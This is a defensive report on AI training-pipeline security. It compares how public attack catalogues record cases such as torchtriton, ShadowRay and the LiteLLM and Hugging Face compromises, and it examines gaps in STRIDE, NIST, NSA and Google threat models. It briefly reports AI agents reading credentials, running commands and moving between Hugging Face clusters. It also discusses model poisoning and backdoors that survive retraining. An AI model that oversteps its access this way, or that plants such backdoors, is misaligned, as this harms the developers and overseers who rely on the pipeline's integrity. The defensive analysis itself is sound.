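The calculation doesn't show that any incident has happened. It also can't show which explanation is right, because the two probabilities are invented. The chance that five incidents all stayed unknown would be about 3% if both probabilities were 0.7, and about 95% if both were 0.1.

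The assumption of independence is doubtful too. One group might attack five developers in the same way, and all five might use similar scanners and get similar legal advice. In the extreme case, where either all five compromises became public or none did, the probability of silence would be 0.91 again. Crude sabotage and subtle backdoors also need separate detection probabilities. A developer would probably notice a model that wrote gibberish, so the public silence is stronger evidence against crude sabotage than against a backdoor that is triggered only by specific words.

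## How well do public catalogues record these attacks?

ATLAS is the best-known public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. By July 2026, it listed two of the nine publicly known major compromises of training pipelines or their software: the torchtriton attack and the first campaign against Ray clusters. Other catalogues list some of the remaining seven, but several of their entries contain mistakes or present suspicions as facts.

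### Where the entries come from

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Who can add one | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | An attack on an AI system | Anyone can propose one; MITRE edits it | A real attack or a realistic exercise |
| ATT&CK | A campaign of computer intrusions | MITRE, with outside contributors | Public reports of what the attackers did |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Anyone can submit a report; editors review it | A published account, usually a news article |
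| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | An AI-related event in the news | Software that collects and classifies articles | News coverage |
| OSV | Vulnerable or malicious versions of an open-source package | Other databases, from which OSV imports records | An advisory in one of those databases |
| CVE | A flaw in a product | Organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers, often at a researcher's request | Enough detail to identify the flaw |
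| CISA's list | A flaw that attackers have used | CISA | A CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear fix |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS and ATT&CK and operates the CVE list for the US government. ATLAS and ATT&CK divide an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

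According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research group that MITRE runs with member companies, ATLAS case studies come from real attacks or from red-team exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. The center (2026) reports that ATLAS has since made case studies easier to submit and moved to monthly releases.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research setting. The top grade, "realized", is for techniques that real attackers have used. The grade applies to the technique, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is for a particular case.

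OSV, CVE and CISA's list describe software, so they may not record an attack. Pip's handling of multiple indexes has had a CVE number since 2018, but that entry doesn't record the 2022 attack on PyTorch. The cases of Microsoft's storage link and ByteDance's intern would be hard to record in these lists because neither involved a product flaw that other users could patch. Ray's lack of a login also seems to be absent from CISA's list, possibly because CISA requires a clear fix for each entry and Ray's developers denied for two years that there was anything to fix.

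### ShadowRay in ATLAS, step by step

ShadowRay is Oligo's name for the first campaign against Ray clusters. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) presents it as seven steps:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What an attacker could do | What Oligo found, according to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Active scanning | Search public addresses for Ray dashboards | Nothing given |
| 2 | Initial access | Exploit public-facing application | Submit jobs without a login | Nothing given |
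| 3 | Collection | AI artifact collection | Collect models and data | Several organisations' work running on the clusters |
| 4 | Credential access | Unsecured credentials | Collect credentials stored on the cluster | SSH keys, cloud keys and tokens for services such as Hugging Face |
| 5 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via cyber means | Send out models and credentials | Reverse shells |
| 6 | Initial access | AI supply chain compromise: model | Use Hugging Face tokens to replace the victim's models | Nothing given |
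| 7 | Impact | Financial harm | Spend the victim's credits or use its GPUs | Cryptocurrency miners |

MITRE uses "can" or "could" in every step of this ATLAS entry, and nobody has reported that the attackers stole or replaced any models. A quick reader could still mistake the steps for a record of models being stolen and then replaced, and a researcher counting the ATLAS incidents that involve model replacement would include this one.

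MITRE's entry dates the incident to 5 September 2023, but the evidence for that date shows only an open port, not a break-in. The entry was last edited on 31 July 2026 and still says Ray offers no authentication, although Ray had added it eight months earlier. It also omits the second campaign.

MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *ShadowRay* (2024), is more cautious. It lists ten techniques and describes what the attackers did with each, such as opening reverse shells, downloading a miner and printing password hashes. None of the ten involves a machine learning model. One technique looks misfiled, because the entry lists running shell commands under a heading for changing the shell's configuration.

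Both entries rest mainly on Oligo's research, so they don't confirm each other. ATT&CK's entry also describes the flaw as unpatched, which was true in December 2024, but the entry is still in its first version under ATT&CK 19 (MITRE, *ShadowRay (C0045)*).

### What the 68 case studies cover

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE labels 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises. Some guides to ATLAS do not make this distinction. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counts 57 "real-world case studies". Many of the exercises targeted real products, but the attackers were researchers.

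MITRE's own labels aren't fully consistent either. It classes a break-in to the code repository of the facial recognition company Clearview AI as an incident, although security researchers carried it out. It classes another researcher's access to exposed copies of the AI agent OpenClaw as an exercise.

On a generous count, 13 of the 68 concern training pipelines. Six of those are incidents: torchtriton, ShadowRay, Clearview's repository, malware hidden in models on Hugging Face, many altered ransomware samples that polluted a shared malware collection, and Tay. Tay was a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft released it in 2016, and users taught it to write abuse within a day. By MITRE's account, that is a confirmed effect on a model (level 4), but the users didn't have to break in, and Tay was far from a frontier model.

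The seven exercises are:

- buying expired web domains that large datasets still link to
- finding container registries that strangers could change
- setting up fake company accounts on Hugging Face
- uploading a model edited to state a false fact
- reclaiming the names of deleted models
- hiding code in a shared notebook
- registering package names that chatbots had invented

The total could easily be a few higher or lower, because it is debatable whether a tampered model that someone only downloads and runs counts as part of a training pipeline.

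ATLAS has also shifted towards chatbots and AI agents, which are the subject of most of the 35 case studies MITRE added in the ten months after September 2025. Only one of those 35, on reclaimed model names, is among the 13. The other 12 come from the 33 case studies ATLAS had in September 2025. Attacks on training software continued during those ten months, with the Lightning hijack, the first LiteLLM compromise and the TanStack worm.

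### Ten cases compared

Only the ATLAS column below covers all ten cases. The last column lists known entries in other catalogues, and a dash there doesn't mean that they lack the case.

| Case | ATLAS, July 2026 | Known entries elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Present with errors | AVID and Wiz: present |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Absent | – |
| Lightning, 2026 | Absent | OSV: present with errors; CVE: present |
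| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Absent | – |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Happened after the release | – |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Present, partly out of date | ATT&CK: present, out of date; OSV and CVE: the flaw is present but disputed; CISA: apparently absent |
| Microsoft's storage link, 2023 | Absent | – |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Absent | OECD: present with an error |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Absent | – |
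| ByteDance, 2024 | Absent | – |

MITRE's release omits the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which is unsurprising because the intrusion happened less than three weeks before the last edits. Later releases may have added it. The release also omits Microsoft's storage link, but delay can't explain that omission because Wiz and Microsoft had described the link almost three years earlier.

ATLAS files torchtriton under a technique that MITRE's *AI Software* defines broadly enough to cover hijacked releases of genuine packages. Ultralytics and Lightning would fit there too, so a lack of suitable categories doesn't explain their absence either. They may be missing because nobody submitted them.

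The torchtriton entry has two errors. It gives its creation date as 3 February 2022, more than ten months before the attack, and repeats the false claim that PyPI takes priority over other indexes.

Mistakes in OSV can do more damage, because security scanners read its records automatically. The text of OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) names both malicious Lightning versions, but the affected-versions field lists only 2.6.3. The record also gives the wrong package name, so a scanner that relied on it would miss both malicious releases. OSV published the record 60 days after Lightning AI first issued its advisory.

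### Two machine-written entries at the OECD

The OECD warns that its monitor doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The monitor's summaries and the reasons for each classification are labelled "AI generated".

According to the summary in the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, TeamPCP stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data. Mistral's advisory neither confirms nor denies the theft of the repositories, and it doesn't mention stolen training data. The OECD entry therefore presents an attacker's claim as fact and may add to it.

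The entry's explanation of its classification names only source code and internal repositories, then adds that the stolen data "relates to AI model training and deployment". A language model could easily turn "data related to training" into "training data", though the phrase may also have come from a news article. The difference matters because code that prepares a dataset is much less sensitive than the dataset.

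The entry on the 2024 intrusion into Hugging Face Spaces shows how such an error can affect the statistics. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which it might. Hugging Face only suspected that the intruder had accessed secrets, but the OECD entry records their exposure as harm that has happened, and so classes the case as an incident. It also lists the cancelling of tokens as part of the harm, although this was Hugging Face's remedy.

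### Who notices an attack, and who reports it?

Security companies reported at least eight of ATLAS's 18 incidents. They find what their products and researchers look for, such as malicious packages, open servers and stolen cloud keys. They would rarely see somebody change a training file on a company's private cluster. The company itself might notice, but it has less reason than a security company to publish the incident.

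Vendors also gain from publishing. Trend Micro called its own ATLAS case study on open container registries "both rare and highly impactful" in a post that also promotes its security platform. The research is still useful. It found more than 8,000 exposed registries, about 70% of which let strangers make changes, but the case study reports no tampering in any of them.

Exposures will nearly always outnumber known intrusions, because anyone can find an exposed system by scanning the internet, while confirming an intrusion takes logs that only the owner can check. ATLAS counts all the registries as one case study, so its number of entries is a poor measure of how many systems are at risk.

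Catalogues based on harm, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, miss a different group of cases, those in which the harm isn't visible. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on a company's GPUs leaves a large bill and a slow cluster, and perhaps prompts a news article. But if an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model, everything stays in place, so there may be no visible victim and nothing for these catalogues to record.

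A well-known attack can appear in several catalogues. ATLAS lists torchtriton as "Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain". AVID (2023), an open database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as AVID-2023-V015, in an entry taken from ATLAS. Wiz (2022) has a short entry for it that was still marked as a stub in October 2025. Someone who merged the three lists by title could count it as three attacks.

Catalogues can also classify the same event differently. The AI Incident Database lists an incident about invented package names "with potential malware". ATLAS classifies the same research as an exercise and records that the package the researchers uploaded was empty.

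### What can the catalogues be used to estimate?

The catalogues can give a minimum number of attacks, once somebody has removed duplicates and checked each entry against its sources. They can't show how common an attack is or whether it is becoming more common. ATLAS more than doubled in ten months, but MITRE also made submission easier over a similar period.

Statisticians sometimes estimate an unknown total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one catalogue lists 20 attacks, another lists 15, and 10 appear in both. The second catalogue includes half of the attacks in the first, so it may include half of all attacks, which would make the total about 30.

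This method works only if the catalogues find their cases independently. If the second had copied five of the shared entries from the first, as AVID did with torchtriton, it would have found only ten attacks by itself, five of them on the first list. It would then seem to catch a quarter of all attacks, and the estimate would rise to 40. Copying therefore makes the estimate too low, and so do famous cases, because they are more likely to reach both lists. The method also can't reliably count attacks that nobody noticed, since they can't appear in either list.

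One well-sourced incident can be more useful to a team writing a threat model than any of these totals, because it proves that an attack route has worked at least once. The team would still need to read the original report, since some catalogue entries, such as ShadowRay's, mix what attackers did with what they could have done.

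## Where do pipeline threat models fall short?

Published guides had already described many of the risks behind the attacks in this record, and the victims or their suppliers hadn't addressed them. But the guides written specifically for AI contain little about laptops and build systems, datasets built to exploit the program that opens them, or thieves who only want keys and computing time.

### How a team makes a threat model

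A team usually starts by drawing a data-flow diagram. It shows the outsiders who send or receive data, the programs that process it, the stores that hold it, and arrows for everything that moves between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries on the arrows.

Next, the team asks what could go wrong with each element. A common checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. For a worker that prepares public datasets, the questions might be:

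| Threat | Question about the worker |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as the worker by using its token? |
| Tampering | Could someone change its code or the files it writes? |
| Repudiation | Could someone change a file and deny it because no log shows who did it? |
| Information disclosure | Could the worker's passwords leak? |
| Denial of service | Could one enormous file stop it? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone who may only upload datasets end up running commands? |

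In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read the credentials of a worker at Hugging Face (information disclosure), ran commands on that worker (elevation of privilege) and used its credentials elsewhere (spoofing).

*Metadata Mappings*, a file from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), matches AI risks to the STRIDE threat categories. It puts data poisoning and changes to a model's source code under tampering. CoSAI categorized each risk by its main effect, which is reasonable for a catalogue, but a real attack often moves through several categories. In the March attack on LiteLLM, tampering with a scanner led to a stolen token, which let the attackers pose as LiteLLM and tamper with its package.

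STRIDE's main weakness is that a team only examines the components in its diagram. If the diagram leaves out the security scanner, nobody asks what a malicious scanner could do. Even if the diagram includes the scanner, someone still has to fix the problems the team finds.

Few of the victims have published their own threat models, so the fairest available test is to compare the cases with public guides.

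### What the guides cover

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI for NIST, the US standards agency. For predictive models, such as image classifiers, it lists six capabilities an attacker might have, one of which is control of the source code, including third-party libraries. Its list for generative models has four capabilities and omits control of the source code, although the paper mentions the risk of third-party dependencies elsewhere. The classification covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it includes poisoned datasets but not packages that steal SSH keys.

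NIST is also planning a more practical set of security controls for AI developers. NIST (2026) put it fourth in a planned series of reports, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed it as a proposal on 20 October 2026. (The project had "AI" in its name until an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead.)

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends ten practices, including hashes, signatures, encryption and access controls. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it applies to training. The agencies concentrate on third-party data, deliberately altered data, and drift (gradual change in the data a deployed model receives).

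Two pieces of the NSA's advice now look weak. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but the 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, gives reason to doubt that this works. The NSA also writes that slow changes in a model's performance probably mean drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack, but a well-made backdoor doesn't change performance until someone uses its trigger.

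Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) comes closest to a real diagram. *SAIF risk map components* describes 12 parts of an AI system, from data sources to the finished application, and SAIF's *Risks* lists 15 things that can go wrong. One of these is "model source tampering", in which an outsider or insider changes a model's code, dependencies or weights.

CoSAI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has separate sections on data poisoning and the security of model training. *Tampering with the foundational model*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, leaves supply chain attacks on infrastructure and open-source software to "other frameworks", but counts machine learning libraries and GPU firmware as part of the supply chain. In a separate catalogue, FINOS cross-references Google's two tampering risks and the "Supply Chain" entry in the list of language-model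 risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

### Is the internal network safe?

Ray's developers left security to the network boundary, and Hugging Face's internal controls didn't stop the agents from moving between clusters.

The guides don't assume that an internal network is safe. NSA recommends a Zero Trust architecture, in which a system checks every request wherever it comes from. Google calls for authentication and authorisation for any access to training environments. Vassilev and colleagues add that a large dataset is often a list of links to other people's servers, so part of the training data lies outside any perimeter a company can defend.

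These compromises mostly resulted from poor security practice rather than gaps in the threat models. Ray is the exception, because a browser flaw bypassed the network boundary that its threat model relied on.

### Laptops, build machines and scanners

Malware ran on developers' devices at OpenAI and Mistral, and a compromised scanner gave attackers LiteLLM's publishing token. None of the 12 parts in Google's diagram is a developer's machine, a build system or a security tool. Google does warn about attackers tampering with "any tools used to create and deploy" a model's code, and its *Secure AI Framework Approach* includes endpoint security, the protection of laptops and other devices. But a team that copied the diagram could overlook developers' laptops because they aren't on it.

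The guides named the risk in general terms but left it out of the parts a team would be most likely to act on. OpenAI, by contrast, had planned for malicious packages but hadn't finished rolling out the protection.

This gap is probably getting wider. According to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, the most common way of working in 2026 gives an AI coding tool access to a developer's whole codebase. A threat model diagram should show the tool separately from the developer, because an attacker could manipulate the tool without stealing the developer's password.

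### Can a dataset attack the program that opens it?

The intrusion into Hugging Face began with a dataset that made a worker expose its files, but the guides mostly discuss how data affects what a model learns. NSA's measures against bad data, for example, deal with false content, duplicates and statistical outliers. The agency also advises organisations to check a dataset for malicious material before storing it, but opening the dataset to check it may be enough to trigger an attack.

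NSA also recommends processing data in secure enclaves, which protect data and calculations from interference by the rest of the machine. Hugging Face instead needed a sandbox to protect the rest of the machine from whoever controlled the data.

The guides cover the danger of malicious code in model files but largely omit it for datasets. Google Cloud describes models that looked safe but contained code for stealing data, and Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* has a section on serialization, the way programs save models to files.

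### How long does a stolen credential work?

Microsoft's storage link and LiteLLM's master key kept working long after they leaked. None of NSA's ten practices is specifically about revoking credentials, although one covers erasing old drives in detail. NSA does refer readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers managing credentials.

This was a failure of practice. LiteLLM had meant to revoke its key, and Microsoft's link went against the company's own advice.

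Short-lived credentials still leave some risk. If a malicious package stays in a build that runs 20 times a day, and each run gets a token that lasts an hour, the attacker can collect 20 new tokens a day until someone removes the package. A threat model should therefore account for both how long one token lasts and how long an attacker could keep getting new ones.

### Who can change the files?

A leak such as Microsoft's storage link can let outsiders replace data as well as read it. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* includes a question about whether access controls prevent "unauthorized reading or copying" of models and datasets. That wording suits a question about theft, but a team that answers yes hasn't established that nobody can replace its data. Google lists integrity management as a separate control.

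The NSA makes the strongest recommendations on this point. It says that whoever changes a dataset should sign the change, and that changes should be recorded in an append-only ledger. Before each training run, the team should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

The guides identified this risk, but teams failed to guard against it in practice. The NSA's procedure addresses data, and teams should extend it to checkpoints, because an intruder who replaces a checkpoint may change the model without touching the data.

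### What does a signature prove?

The signatures on the malicious TanStack packages and on LiteLLM's October version were genuine, but an attacker had influenced what the build systems signed.

NSA warns that signed information about the origin of a photograph or other media file can't show whether the content is "true", but it doesn't apply the same warning to training data. It recommends signing a dataset when it arrives. The signature makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show whether the dataset was already malicious.

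The gap in pipeline threat models comes partly from the guides and partly from how people interpret signatures. The SLSA standard was fairly precise about what an attestation covers, but several reports on TanStack misread it. A threat model should have a separate entry for an attacker who can get a bad file signed.

### Poisoned models or stolen keys?

Most known intruders wanted credentials, computing time or files they could use for extortion. Google's list of 15 risks doesn't include credential theft in general. Its only availability risk is overloading a model with expensive queries, which doesn't cover cryptocurrency mining on a training cluster.

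Google's *SAIF Risk Map* uses the 2022 PyTorch attack as its example of model source tampering, which it says shows up either in the code or in the model's behaviour. But the attack isn't known to have altered a model. A team that monitored only its model's behaviour would not have noticed the malicious package copying the team's SSH keys.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary theft, and they tell readers to consider software, networks and storage as well. They cite a paper called *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which refers to the calculations behind many of the subtlest attacks on models. The AI guides don't cover these crimes, partly because they were never meant to.

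The emphasis on poisoning is defensible because a backdoor in a widely used model could harm many people, while a cryptocurrency miner usually costs its victim money. But a team that plans only for poisoning will be unprepared for the attacks that have happened most often.

### Isn't this just ordinary software security?

The best objection is that most of these failures have little to do with machine learning. Google Cloud argues that AI development resembles ordinary software development, so existing security measures "should readily adapt". Maruseac (2024) told a NIST webinar that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel for security".

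The objection is right about how attackers get in, since leaked keys, hijacked packages and open servers are problems for any software company. Even a dataset that runs code resembles an office document with a malicious macro. LiteLLM would have needed to revoke its master key whatever kind of software it made.

Pipeline threat models are less convincing about what happens after a break-in. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) quotes NIST's view that model integrity and training data security create risks "distinct from traditional software". Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations can often audit open-source software but may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way. They also cite a theoretical method for planting undetectable backdoors, though it isn't known to be practical.

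Retraining may not solve the problem either. Google notes that an attacker can put a backdoor in a model's architecture, the code that defines its layers. Such a backdoor can survive full retraining, according to Google, so a team that threw away the weights but kept that code would reproduce it.

Maruseac's slides also list as a difference that data, code, settings and models are "intertwined" in AI. An ordinary threat model will cover most of the ways into a training pipeline. The additions for machine learning should mainly address evidence and recovery, such as how the team would identify its last clean checkpoint and whether it still has the data and code that produced it.

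Even if the objection is right, some AI guides leave ordinary attacks to general security guides, and a machine learning team may read only the AI guide and miss those attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say explicitly that teams need both kinds of guide.

### A small pipeline, redrawn

Suppose five people fine-tune an open model to sort customers' letters. They download public datasets, clean them on a worker and keep the results in a data store. A training job reads the data, saves checkpoints in the same store and publishes the finished model to a registry. The team's first diagram has a trust boundary, marked ║, only where something arrives from the internet:

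```
Public data ─║─> Worker ──> Data store <──> Training job ──> Registry
PyPI ───────║─> Training job
```

After reading about the cases, the team draws it again:

```
Public data ─║─> Worker ─║─> Data store <─║─> Training job ─║─> Registry
PyPI ───────║─> Build machine ─║─> Training job
Scanner ────║─> Build machine
Laptops ────║─> Build machine, data store, training job
```

The build machine, scanner and laptops were there all along, but nobody had drawn them. The new boundaries need rules:

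| New boundary | Rule | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker to data store | The worker can add files to one folder and can't change anything else | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| Data store to training job | The job compares data and checkpoints with hashes in a log that nobody can edit | Microsoft's storage link |
| Training job to registry | A separate account publishes models after a person approves them | Hugging Face tokens found by Lasso |
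| Scanner to build machine | The scanner runs in a job that has no publishing credentials | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
| Build machine to training job | The job accepts an image only if its build record names the right repository | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
| Laptops to everything else | Each person has a separate account, and changes to shared software need a second person | OpenAI, Mistral and ByteDance |

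The two original boundaries also need stricter rules. The worker now opens public datasets in a sandbox that can't reach the cloud's metadata service, and the build machine waits a week before accepting a new package from PyPI.

In the first design, the worker might hold a token for the whole data store, so an intruder who took over the worker through a malicious dataset could replace a checkpoint and have the training job continue from it. In the second, the intruder could only add files to one folder. They could still falsify any other dataset the worker was cleaning at the time, so the team should use a fresh worker for each dataset and delete that worker afterwards.

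Six new boundaries are a lot for five people to maintain, and Google Cloud warns that security measures rarely work when developers can't or won't use them. The team should probably start by restricting the worker's access to the data store and removing the training job's publishing rights. Both changes limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack, and neither adds much daily work.
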